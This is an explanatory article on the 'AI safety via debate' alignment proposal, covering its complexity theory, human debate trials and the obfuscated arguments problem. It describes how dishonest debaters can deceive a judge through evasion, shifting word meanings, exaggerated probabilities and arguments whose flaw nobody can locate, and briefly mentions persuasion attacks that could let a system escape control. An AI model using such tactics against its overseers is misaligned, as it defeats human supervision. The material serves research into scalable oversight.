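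*AI safety via debate* also considers using a new pair of debaters at every step. A later debater would then have no reason to defend a lie told by an earlier one on the same side. But the judge would have to rate individual statements in the middle of a debate, which can be harder than judging the finished debate, just as an amateur who can easily see who won a game of Go often cannot say which moves were mistakes.

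Training models to debate could make them less capable, since a model might know an answer but lack the capacity to defend it. Irving and colleagues answered that ordinary training often needs helper networks too, that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, and that answers nobody can explain may be too dangerous to use anyway. They treated this as a problem of competitiveness, since developers might prefer stronger systems trained in other ways. It can also affect honesty, because a debater who cannot defend a right answer may lose to one who defends a wrong answer well.

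### Training systems to persuade

Irving and colleagues worried that rewarding a powerful system for convincing people might train it to deceive them, but they found that the obvious fixes seemed to make things worse. For example, one could reward both debaters when both are honest. Since nobody can define honesty in advance, the judge would have to reward statements that look honest. The debaters could then cooperate on lies that fit together, whereas debate relies on each debater gaining something by exposing the other.

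An extreme version of the worry is that a system might find words that make a person do something dangerous. "AI safety via debate" considers it unlikely that a single short sentence could do this. If debaters can make only short statements, an attack would take several of them, and the opposing debater could win by pointing it out. A debater suddenly winning every game in which it moved first would also be a warning sign, but it would come too late if the first successful attack let the system escape control.

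Dai asked Irving and colleagues how anyone could know that Bob would recognise every such attack and convince the judge in time. He added that an attack need not show up as a winning streak. A judge with a weakness for conspiracy theories might be vulnerable only on questions about history or current events. The co-author who replied said he was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack". He thought short sentences help but don't solve the problem. Nobody could test this properly in 2018, because human debaters can use only the tricks people can think of.

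### When the liar chooses the randomness

Theorists could use pen and paper to work on the problem with random simulations. In the PSPACE proof, Alice and Bob keep halving a long simulation until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single step. This works if every step has only one correct result. If steps involve chance, several results are acceptable, and Alice can choose whichever suits her.

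Suppose the question is whether a reservoir will overflow in the next 100 days. Each day it rains with probability one half, and the reservoir overflows only if it rains almost every day. Alice says it will overflow and presents a simulation in which it rains on all 100 days. Bob can direct the debate to any day, but the judge will find only that it rained and the water rose, which is normal. No single step is false, but the chance of 100 rainy days in a row is about 1 in 10^30.

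One solution is to write the randomness into the question by listing in advance which days are rainy. Every step then has one correct result again, so the problem does not contradict the theorem. But the debaters now need to know the state midway through this particular run. In a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow quickly, they may have to work through every step to find it. Irving and colleagues thought real systems probably could not learn to play such a game.

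Bob could instead point to an implausible development, such as rain on all of the first 50 days when about 25 rainy days would be normal. "AI safety via debate" doubts that such a giveaway always exists. In a more complicated simulation, the totals might all look ordinary even though an intricate combination of events produced the unlikely result.

Bob could also present a second simulation in which the days are just as normal but the reservoir stays half full. This shows the judge that a single run cannot settle the question. But a dishonest Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. If she presents a typical run without an overflow, he can answer with 100 days of rain, and the judge again sees two runs in which every day looks normal. Irving and colleagues left open whether a natural protocol exists for such simulations. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues offered a solution for random computations.

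Statistics cause a milder problem. To check the average of a million numbers, the debaters have to halve the data about 20 times before they reach a single number. They also have to describe each subset they discuss in terms the judge understands, and compute its average.

### Perfect judges and unlimited debaters

In their plans for future work, Irving and colleagues wrote that their theory leaves out many important considerations. It assumes that judges are limited but make no errors, and that debaters have unlimited computing power. They called for richer theoretical models but did not propose one.

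A commenter on the paper by Irving and colleagues described a problem that could arise when computing power is limited. If Alice has time to prepare, she can run a large computation that Bob has not run and cannot repeat during the debate, and then lie about the result.

As a partial answer, *AI safety via debate* suggests letting each debater see the other's activations, the internal values a neural network computes as it works. Alice and Bob can be two copies of the same network, so Bob could in effect read Alice's thoughts. The paper says this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Bob might know that Alice is lying about her computation and still have no evidence to show the judge.

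*AI safety via debate* presents debate as a partial solution that developers would probably need to combine with other safety methods. A system trained through debate can still fail in situations unlike its training, and the training process itself could be unsafe even if it would eventually produce honest debaters.

### The case for experiments with people

In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving described two ways to make progress before models could hold a full debate. One was to run very short debates between models, in which one model answers a question and another marks the word or phrase where the answer goes wrong. The other was to replace the models with people. Irving and his OpenAI colleague Amanda Askell had argued for this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, because whether judges can tell who is right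 is a question about people.

"AI safety via debate" lists what a good experiment needs. The experimenters must know the right answer, but the judge must not know it. The wrong answer has to be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The judge needs some facts to check, but the honest debater should not be able to write out a full proof. The debaters' voices and timing should not reveal who is lying.

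Experts know enough to debate a difficult question, but few of them have practised telling a consistent false story about their own field. If they lie badly, the honest side wins and debate looks better than it is. Irving and Askell worried more about this false reassurance than about experiments that make debate look too weak.

"AI safety via debate" reports a few informal debates between experts on theoretical computer science. In one, about whether P and BPP, two classes of problems, are probably equal, even the lay judge who was in the room picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question and took so little part that the honest debater never found out.

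In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. It was about how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability, the problem of whether some input makes a logical circuit output "true". Most experts believe this takes exponential time, but the liar claimed to have a fast algorithm. The honest debater asked for the details of one step, and the liar said that it subtracts an amount from one amplitude and adds it to another. Amplitudes are numbers whose squares give probabilities, so their squares must add up to 1. The squares of 0.6 and 0.8 do, but moving 0.1 from the second amplitude to the first gives 0.7 and 0.7, whose squares add up to 0.98.

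Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and the honest one used theirs to show that probabilities must add up to 1. The liar replied that the algorithm corrects the numbers after each step, and the honest debater answered that the laws of physics must hold before the correction too. Several people also judged the finished transcript, and everyone identified the liar. Irving and Askell did not count this as real data, but the two debates suggest that letting the judge ask questions can matter a lot.

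Irving and Askell also hoped that some people would be unusually good judges. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, and brief training still improved people's forecasts one or two years later. For debate, such skill would have to carry over from subjects where experimenters can check the verdict to subjects where nobody can. Irving and Askell also could not rule out needing tens of thousands of people to make tens of millions of short judgements.

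*AI safety via debate* suggests that a negative result from experiments with human debaters might be more believable than a positive one. Success with people might not carry over to much stronger machines. But according to the paper, alignment is likely to become harder as systems improve, so a method that fails with people would probably fail with machines too.

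## Human debate trials and the rules they led to

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates of the kind Irving and Askell had called for, with people taking the role of the AI systems. Barnes and colleagues described this work in a 2020 post, and Barnes and Christiano followed with a second post that December. Dishonest debaters rarely needed clever lies to win, because they could dodge questions, use words in two senses or waste time. The team changed the rules in response to each of these tactics.

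### Physics puzzles and lay judges

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but confuse most people. For example, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water. When it melts, does the water level fall, rise or stay the same? It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight in water. A cube with 900 grams of ice displaces 900 grams of water, then melts into 900 grams of water. The bubble makes the cube float higher but adds almost no weight.

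Suitable questions were hard to find. Judges had to get them wrong on their own, debaters had to be sure of the answer, and a single simple argument could not be enough to settle them. The team ran into trouble with a question about slinkies because the debaters could not find a convincing explanation of the spring's behavior, although videos show it. Other questions turned out to be vague once someone tried to argue for the wrong answer. The team later added a "question-definer", a person who explained what the wording meant without seeing the debate or knowing the answer.

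One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. At first they exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters. The team planned to have Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judge the transcripts, and to compare their verdicts with those of judges who had no help or had read only a single explanation, right or wrong. It gave up this plan partly because the workers rushed. But even smart, motivated judges who talked with the debaters for about an hour did not reliably find the right answer.

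The team then set a target that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. To reach it, the team ran debates mostly among its own members, looked at how the liar had won, and changed the rules. It also screened outside judges. They had to answer all five questions in a reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the puzzles would be hard for them.

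Neither post reports how often judges were right, before or after any rule change. In August 2020, Barnes advertised for people who were good at argument and deception to play against trained honest debaters, and considered offering prizes for dishonest wins. The December post gives no win rates for such debates either. Barnes told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for what she had been doing. The trials are good evidence that certain tricks exist, since one debate is enough to show a trick, but much weaker evidence that the new rules stopped them.

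### Liars who avoid the question

Debate theory assumes that the honest debater can steer the debate to the flaw in a lie, but nothing in the free-text debates ensured this. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The liar asked what "varying" meant and then asked a new question. Judges had trouble keeping track of who had answered what, and debaters often just repeated their most convincing point.

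More careful reading would not have solved this. As Barnes explained to Filan, if two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a judge who doesn't understand the problem cannot tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters do know, so the new rules let them narrow the debate:

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time, in at most 250 characters.
2. Both object to parts of the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
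3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When nobody challenges an objection any more, or the debate reaches a maximum depth, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a prime-counting example similar to the one in the 2018 paper. A dispute about how many primes there are up to 20 narrows to whether there are one or two between 5 and 10, and the judge only has to decide that question.

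Both debaters have to make their own case. Before this rule, liars often did well by choosing how to break down the problem, and the honest debater spent the whole debate attacking that approach without presenting a better one.

The team told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. A debater caught in a lie therefore loses, and a claim that both accept counts as true. This is easier than weighing two whole arguments. The assumption does no harm under optimal play if honesty beats every lie, but it might during training, when both models may still be lying. If judges reliably reward only complete honesty, a model gains nothing by lying a little less, and it may never learn to be honest.

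Irving and colleagues had not listed evasion among their worries. They had said that a debater who switches arguments should lose, but this does not help if the debater never states a clear argument.

### True claims that add up to a lie

Narrowing the debate to one claim created a new problem. Suppose a liar argues that the water level in a glass rises when an ordinary ice cube melts, because part of the ice sticks out of the water and displaces nothing, and this part runs into the glass as it melts. Both claims are true, but the conclusion is false because the ice below the surface takes up less room once it melts, which exactly makes up for the added water. The honest debater still has to attack one of the two claims, even though neither is wrong.

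Barnes and Christiano's solution was to add a question to every round: given the answers in this round, which answer to the main question is better? The honest debater can choose this question for the next round and use it to explain what the liar left out.

The team also stopped asking judges whether claims were true, because some claims are hard to classify. France has no king, for instance, so it is unclear whether "the king of France is bald" is false or merely confused. Judges instead compared two answers to the same question, so a debater who said that something was probably true could beat an opponent who claimed to be certain without good reason.

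However, asking which answer is "better" brings in the judge's values. Barnes told Filan that teams in American student debating sometimes argue that the judge has a moral duty to vote for them, regardless of the facts. An AI debater could try the same thing. Barnes did not think the rules should forbid all such arguments, because many questions people want to ask an AI system are about what they should do.

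Irving and colleagues had foreseen that debaters might make misleading statements. They suggested that judges punish a debater for misleading behaviour once the opponent exposes it, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered. But they did not mention that a debate about a single claim might give the opponent no chance to expose it.

### Changing what a word means

In another debate, the liar argued that when trapped air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. Suppose the iceberg displaces 900 millilitres of water, 700 by the ice and 200 by the air. After the air escapes, the ice alone displaces 900. The ice displaces more than before, but the iceberg as a whole displaces the same amount, so the tub doesn't overflow.

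The liar could use either meaning of "the iceberg". If the honest debater denied that the displacement had increased, the liar claimed to mean only the ice. If the honest debater denied that this would make the tub overflow, the liar claimed to mean the ice and the air. Explaining the trick sometimes worked, but not reliably, because the honest debater had few characters for it and the judge was mostly looking at one part of the argument. Judges couldn't just punish vague language, because honest debaters also have to be vague when space is short.

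Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but this was impossible because a debate could go in too many directions. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, proposed the solution of questioning a version of the debater that does not know what happened later in the debate.

In cross-examination, the system saves a copy of a debater whenever that debater makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, in up to 200 characters. The copy has not seen which part of the argument the opponent attacked, so it cannot tailor its answer to the attack. The opponent can ask about ten times and choose which answers to show the judge, who spends no time on the rest.

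If the copies of the iceberg debater consistently say they meant only the ice, the honest debater accepts that the ice's displacement increased and attacks the claim that the tub will overflow. If they consistently say they meant the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increased. If the copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge two contradictory answers.

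A copy might also refuse to answer clearly, for example by saying that a claim is badly phrased and neither true nor false. The opponent can then quote this answer if the liar later relies on the claim. Barnes and colleagues thought this would make evasion difficult, but they did not rule out that a mixture of evasion and inconsistency could still win.

Irving and colleagues had not listed ambiguous language as a problem, although their MNIST experiment had shown how much a liar gains from not having to commit to an answer.

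### Cross-examination without copies

Developers can restart a model from an earlier point in a debate but can't do this with a person, so the team came up with two substitutes.

In the first, called backtracking, the debaters tell each other as much as possible about what they mean. If an answer under cross-examination surprises the opponent, the debaters go back to the original statement, settle its meaning and replay the debate from there, so that the opponent can make different moves. This works only if both debaters act in good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back so that the debate never ends.

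The other substitute uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the others debate. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his story, Bob's partner reads the debate and Bob's notes up to the original statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and guesses which of the two answers came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins. This gives Bob a reason to write clear notes and stick to them.

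Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they published it, and a commenter soon found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose the debate should accuse the other side of changing its story, whether or not it has. The December post describes a simpler version in which the partner answers the cross-examination questions directly.

AI debaters avoid these difficulties, but cross-examination might make their training unstable. A dishonest debater does best when its copies give consistent answers that its opponent, another copy of the same model, cannot predict. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates cannot coordinate secretly and lose unless they make the same move. The other team can predict and beat any fixed plan, but teammates who choose at random usually fail to match.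 The researchers suspected that the debate game had no equilibrium, in which case training would have no stable strategy to settle on.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also extends what debate can do in theory. The ordinary halving protocol works only if Alice can write down the complete state of a computation at its halfway point. If the state is too large for the judge to read, she can only describe it vaguely. Bob then has to choose one half to challenge, and a dishonest Alice can fill in the details afterwards to make that half look correct.

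The tiling problem shows how cross-examination prevents this. Alice claims that tiles from a certain set can cover a square floor 2^100 tiles wide, with all neighbouring edges matching. The floor has about 10^60 tiles, so nobody can write down the whole arrangement. If Bob asks Alice about one tile and then about its neighbour, she can always name a neighbour that fits, even if no arrangement works for the whole floor.

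With cross-examination, Bob questions separate copies of Alice that the system saved when she made her claim. He asks one copy about a tile and another about its neighbour. Neither knows what he asked the other, so they can't adjust their answers to match. If the copies always give the same answer for each position, Alice has in effect committed to a complete floor. When no correct floor exists, at least two neighbouring tiles must clash, and Bob can show them to the judge. If the copies answer inconsistently, he can ask several of them about the same tile until two disagree.

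Problems like this one belong to NEXP. Ordinary debate stays within PSPACE because all possible debates can be played through one at a time. This method does not work with cross-examination, because the copies must give the same answers in every line of debate.

The result requires debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which two of the 10^60 tiles clash, and an honest Alice has to know a correct arrangement of the whole floor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later used cross-examination in formal protocols, including ones for debaters with limited computing power.

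### Paying to choose the next topic

The structured rules did not specify who should choose the objection for the next round. In early debates the team let the liar choose, to make the test as hard as possible. The alternative was to pick a debater at random each round, but then a liar could ask the same question on each of their turns, and the debate might never reach a point the judge could understand. Debate is useless if a liar can always force a draw, even if the liar never wins.

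Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater chooses, and if both are, one of them is picked at random to choose.

Suppose that a debater gains ten points for winning and loses one for each choice. An honest debater who needs four choices to reach a false claim ends up six points ahead. A liar can also give up points to keep the debate going, but if the opponent has said nothing false, the liar loses a point each time and finds no flaw. Debaters therefore have a reason to continue only if they know where the mistake is.

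Irving and colleagues had not named this problem. Their game limited the number of statements, so it could not go on forever, but a liar could still have wasted the available statements. They discussed players who delay a loss only to show how a debater might honestly argue that a question would take too long to settle.

### Why winning is the wrong reward for probabilities

Debaters often have to make claims they are not certain of. Suppose the honest probability of a claim is 98%, but the liar says 99.99%. If the claim is true, the liar's answer looks better because it is closer to 100%. A rule that rewards the better answer therefore makes the liar win 98% of the time. Training debaters to win under this rule would teach both of them to exaggerate.

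Barnes and Christiano's remedy was a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. One such rule is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability a debater gave to what turned out to be true. Its scores are zero or below, and higher is better.

| The claim is | How often | Honest debater (98%) | Liar (99.99%) | Liar's lead |
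|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 98% | −0.0202 | −0.0001 | +0.0201 |
| False | 2% | −3.912 | −9.210 | −5.298 |
| Average | | −0.098 | −0.184 | −0.086 |

The liar still does better in 98 cases out of 100, but only by 0.02 points each time, or about 2 points in total. In the other two cases the liar loses by about 5.3 points each, or 10.6 in total. Over 100 claims, the liar ends up about 8.6 points behind. This scoring discourages exaggeration only if training rewards debaters for their average score. If training rewarded whoever had more points after each claim, the liar would again win 98 times out of 100.

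Irving and colleagues had come close to describing this problem. They wanted debaters to state their confidence in weak evidence, and they proposed graded scores to discourage gambling. But they did not propose a scoring rule for probabilities or point out that a debater who exaggerates slightly can win almost every time.

### When two answers depend on each other

Probabilities can also mislead when a debater states them separately for claims that depend on each other. Suppose a liar says there are 19 primes up to 64, 11 in the first half of the range and 8 in the second. The honest debater knows the total is 18 but has not counted either half. At least one of the liar's counts must be wrong, and the honest debater considers each equally likely to be right.

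If the honest debater gives each count a probability of 50%, a judge who treats the two as independent will conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are right, when the real chance is zero. Under Barnes and Christiano's rule, a debater who answers an opponent's question must assume that the opponent's answers to their own earlier questions are correct. The honest debater therefore gives the first count a probability of 50% and the second zero, because if there are 11 primes in the first half, there can be only 7 in the second.

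Irving and colleagues had raised the broader problem of evidence whose pieces interact. Conditioning lets the honest debater say precisely that the liar's counts cannot both be right, but it does not identify which one is wrong. In a long argument with hundreds of such claims, both debaters may be unable to find out. The team had no rule that fixed this.

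## The obfuscated arguments problem

Most of the rules from the human trials rely on the honest debater knowing where the lie is. In their December 2020 post, Barnes and Christiano described how a liar can get around these rules without dodging questions or changing what words mean. The liar builds a long argument in which some step is wrong, but nobody, including the liar, can tell which one.

An obfuscated argument contains a mistake that neither debater can find. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion in a thousand steps, only a few of which are wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know the argument contains a mistake, but not where it is. If the judge asks Bob, the honest debater, about any particular step, the most he can truthfully say is that it has a small chance of being wrong.

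An honest argument can look almost the same. Suppose Bob defends a true conclusion in a thousand steps, all of which have to hold, and Alice says there must be a mistake somewhere but she can't find it. In both debates, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doubts. All of Bob's steps are right, and so are almost all the steps in Alice's earlier argument, so checking a few steps is unlikely to show the judge which argument is flawed.

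Bob could avoid this problem by convincing the judge that Alice would have found any mistake in his argument. Her failure to name one would then count in his favor. But Alice might have missed a mistake, or Bob may not know whether she would have. Even if he knows she would have found one, he may know it only from having seen many similar arguments, which is hard to explain to a judge.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. A draw is enough to cause a problem, because a judge who cannot separate truth from lies cannot give a useful reward.

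### One false claim in 1,024

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show that a liar can make the flaw arbitrarily hard to find. Their construction uses the logical implication X ⇒ Y ("if X, then Y"), which is false only when X is true and Y is false.

Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, and claims both A and A ⇒ F, which together imply F. Her first claim is wrong if A is false, and her second is wrong if A is true. For example, she could say that a coin in a sealed box shows heads, and that if it shows heads, Paris is in Spain. Everyone knows that exactly one of these claims is false, but they can't tell which without opening the box.

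Alice then splits each claim again, slightly differently. To defend a claim X, she picks another 50% statement B and claims B ⇒ X and (B ⇒ X) ⇒ X. If X is true, both new claims are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false: the first if B is true, and the second if B is false. She does this for A with B, and for A ⇒ F with a statement C, which gives four claims.

| What is actually the case | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
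|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false, B true | **false** | true | true | true |
| A false, B false | true | **false** | true | true |
| A true, C true | true | true | **false** | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | **false** |

Each row contains exactly one false claim, and the four rows are equally likely if A, B and C are independent. The change in method matters because if Alice defended A by claiming B and B ⇒ A, then B could be false even when A is true. That would give Bob extra mistakes to find.

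Every further split doubles the number of claims. After ten splits, the tree has 1,024 claims at its ends, called leaves, and still only one is false. A judge who checks 20 leaves at random finds it about 2% of the time. Bob can choose which branch to follow, but to reach the false leaf he would have to know whether each of ten statements is true in turn, starting with A. He can only guess at each one, with even odds, so his chance of reaching the false leaf is 1 in 1,024.

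The judge also learns very little from checking a few leaves. Suppose the judge initially thinks Alice's argument is equally likely to be honest or obfuscated. If the judge then checks 20 random leaves and finds nothing wrong, the probability that the argument is honest rises only to about 50.5%.

Asking for probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. Bob can honestly say that each leaf is 99.9% likely to be true. If a judge treated the 1,024 leaves as independent, the chance that all of them are true would be about 36% at 99.9% each, but about 90% at 99.99% each. The verdict would depend on a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the probability of each leaf, which no person can judge reliably.

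The rules from the human trials don't help. Even if Alice commits to every detail of her argument under cross-examination, Bob still doesn't know where the flaw is. The rule that lets a debater give up points to choose the next topic is worse for him. At one point per choice, he would give up ten points to follow the tree to the bottom, for a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning ten.

### A factor nobody can find

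Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a number with 2,048 binary digits. It is the product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find. The debaters argue about whether the number is prime.

Bob can show that the number is not prime without knowing its factors. For instance, if p is an odd prime, 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 15, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 cannot be prime. The calculation doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5. Tests of this kind are fast even for huge numbers, and Bob can add a proof that his test is correct.

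Alice picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. She chooses X so that both debaters think a factor is about equally likely to be on either side. She can limit both claims to numbers below the square root of RSA-2048, so that only one claim is false, since exactly one of the two prime factors is smaller than the square root. She can then keep splitting the range until, after about a thousand splits, one number is left, which the judge can check by division.

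At every stage, Bob knows that one of Alice's claims is false, but he can't always tell which one. Otherwise he could follow the false claims to the factor, which is far too hard for him to find. Alice can likewise say that Bob's proof must contain a mistake but that she doesn't know where.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look different. Bob might convince the judge that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If nobody can find a mistake in his proof, it is probably right, but failing to find a factor is almost no evidence that none exists. Barnes made the same point to Filan, adding that the proof would be fairly short. This case would be harder to make for a long proof in an unfamiliar field, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

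### Icebergs, trains and a ball on a string

Alice can't use sealed boxes and claims about Paris in an ordinary debate, because the judge would see that they have nothing to do with the question. Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct arguments that sound more natural. Alice picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and matter enough that she can use it to support her answer.

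Suppose a debater has to argue that a company will make a profit next year, when both debaters know it will not. She could claim that the company's sales will grow by 5% and that this growth would be enough for a profit. At least one of these claims must be wrong, but it may be unclear which. She can support each with further claims of the same kind. After many repetitions, either she is defending something true, or the judge has let her use so many false assumptions that she can easily defend almost any conclusion.

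As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for all the physics questions they were studying. They published argument trees for three of them, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each tree splits the liar's answer into subquestions whose answers are supposed to imply it, then splits those subquestions again. The only easy way they saw to find the mistake was to look at every part of the tree. Near the top, it was always unclear which half contained the mistake.

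They also drew parts of two honest trees for comparison, and these had similar problems. Each had around 30 questions with less than half of the tree filled in. At the leaf where the debaters disagreed most, one was about 100% sure and the other was 96% sure. The judge would often have to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

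In an argument about three icebergs, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had decided one of the questions in the middle of the argument. The debater would have needed to rebuild that part to account for all the forces on the iceberg, including the buoyancy of the air. This suggests that the honest debater needs both a true answer and an argument that a person without much physics can check at every point.

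Obfuscated arguments can appear in free-text debates too. Barnes and Christiano gave examples but found it harder to tell how much obfuscation helped the liar, because the liar could also dodge questions, use ambiguous words or deliberately misunderstand the other side. The structured rules blocked many of those other tactics, which made obfuscated arguments easier to see.

### From PSPACE to MA

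The theorem that debate can solve PSPACE problems, and its extension to NEXP with cross-examination, assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected to have such debaters, but they hoped that a trained model would have compact ways to think about problems whose full explanation to a person would be exponentially long. In a debate, the model would need to explain only the few parts that the other side disputed.

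They came to see this hope as too optimistic. If the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that this debater can verify with that power. In complexity terms, limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces what debate can establish from PSPACE to MA.

In MA, the whole proof has to be short enough to check in polynomial time. Bob can reliably find a flaw in an argument if he has time to check all of it. But another checker with the same computing power could also find the flaw, so the debate stops being a way to make much longer arguments trustworthy.

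Random checks can also work if an argument is robust, meaning that its conclusion fails only when many steps are wrong. If a false conclusion requires errors in at least 10% of the steps, 50 random checks will find one of them more than 99% of the time. The liar's tree with one false leaf among 1,024 is hard to check at random because a single mistake makes the conclusion false.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows how this can make debate less efficient. Suppose a model can answer a question in 1,000 steps, but each step would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. In a recursive debate, where debaters repeatedly break one disputed claim into smaller ones, Alice would write down her 1,000 steps, Bob would pick one, and Alice would explain only that step. The two lists total 2,000 steps. But if Bob doesn't know which step is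 wrong, he has to expand all of them, which takes the full million steps.

Debate could still save the judge a lot of work. Barnes and Christiano thought it might verify arguments too large for people to understand unaided, provided the arguments are small compared with the computing power used in training. They called the problem a quantitative limitation but believed many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough.

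Their reason was that experts can often be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson can check at every step. Experts use concepts that make their reasoning much shorter, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience. Once someone translates the reasoning into simple steps, those concepts may no longer help find mistakes in it.

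*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also questions whether the PSPACE theorem carries over to practice. The paper says it is "tempting" to conclude that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, but argues that research on supervision should focus on learning instead.

### Why amplification has the same weakness

Irving and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that debate and amplification make similar assumptions about people. Amplification relies on a model's answers to subquestions. In a comment under their 2020 post, Barnes or Christiano explained that this fails when the model doesn't know how to answer the subquestions.

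Suppose a person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime, and asks the model whether the number has a factor in each of a thousand ranges. The model can't find a factor in any range. If it answers "no" every time, it is right about 999 ranges and wrong about one. The person combines the answers and concludes that the number is prime, although the model could have given the right answer with a simple primality test.

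A badly chosen set of subquestions is enough to cause this, even if no one lies. The person can't always tell such a set from one that leads to the right answer without working through the whole tree. Training the questioner as an adversary, as Irving and colleagues had suggested, doesn't help if the adversary can't locate the wrong answer either.

### Writing out the whole argument first

A commenter suggested that, before the debate, both debaters write out their complete arguments in language the judge understands and read each other's. Bob could then quote any passage in Alice's argument that contradicts another or lacks support, and Alice would have to answer with the sentences that support it.

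One author agreed that this works and said it was close to how they imagined running debates in practice. But it works only when the arguments are short enough to write down, so debate would still be limited to the complexity class MA. Barnes and Christiano had also noted that complicated debate rules are unnecessary if there is enough computing power to check every step, because both debaters could submit full arguments and a model trained to imitate human judgement could look for mistakes.

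The amount of writing can be a serious drawback. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large change to a computer program. Alice would have to document how and why every piece of code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. In a recursive debate, she would explain only the function that Bob questions. Writing everything out works for some questions, but it gives up much of what made debate attractive.

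### Debating whether the argument is suspicious

Another commenter proposed that Bob start a new debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. One author called this the obvious next step, but worried that Bob's reasons might be hard to defend. For example, Bob might have solved many physics problems and feel that Alice's approach makes this one unnecessarily messy, but a judge without that experience couldn't check that feeling.

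Even if Bob suspects an argument is flawed, it is still a problem if he can't explain his suspicion to the judge. Barnes told Filan that she might recognise a strange argument in mechanics, since arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

Barnes and Christiano looked for other warning signs of obfuscation. An obfuscated argument often has little to do with how the debater reached the conclusion, but honest debaters also have to explain their conclusions differently from how they reached them, because they may have used shortcuts that the judge doesn't trust. Length is not a reliable sign either, since honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step.

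There may still be signs that nobody has found. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error across many claims. This is easy with prime factors but may be difficult for many other questions, and researchers may be able to tell when it is. The commenter suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument about a primality test and studying why it is hard.

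One of the post's authors replied that weaker versions are probably common. Asked for the best design for a bridge, Alice may offer the best she has found while knowing that more work would produce a better one. Bob can often beat her by searching longer, so giving one side more resources can test the answer. With RSA-2048, a little more time doesn't help Bob, because he has nothing to show until he finds a factor. Theorists would need to show that such large gaps occur only when a problem has some special structure that a protocol can use.

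### Knowledge that comes from experience

Barnes and Christiano suggested that some knowledge may need a method other than debate. They distinguished between knowledge gained through step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained by finding patterns in data. A doctor might recognise a disease from a scan because the scan resembles hundreds of earlier ones, without being able to give a chain of reasons.

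A model could try to defend this kind of knowledge in a debate. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that claims a rule of thumb worked equally well on both halves of its training data. The other debater could challenge the claim about one half, split that half again and continue down to a single example. But neither debater is likely to remember how well the rule worked on each part of the data. An honest claim about experience can therefore have the same problem as an obfuscated argument.

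Christiano proposed an alternative called learning the prior, also known as imitative generalisation. It is meant to make the patterns a model learns from data trustworthy, so that people don't have to verify each use of them through debate. Even if it works, it doesn't make debate safe for step-by-step reasoning, because Alice's argument about RSA-2048 would still contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

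Lies about learned patterns may also be harder to maintain than this suggests. The reader who commented on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discussed a model that learns to translate from text in only one language. The model could not easily explain why its translations are right, but a false translation might soon lead to contradictions elsewhere.

### How strong the evidence is

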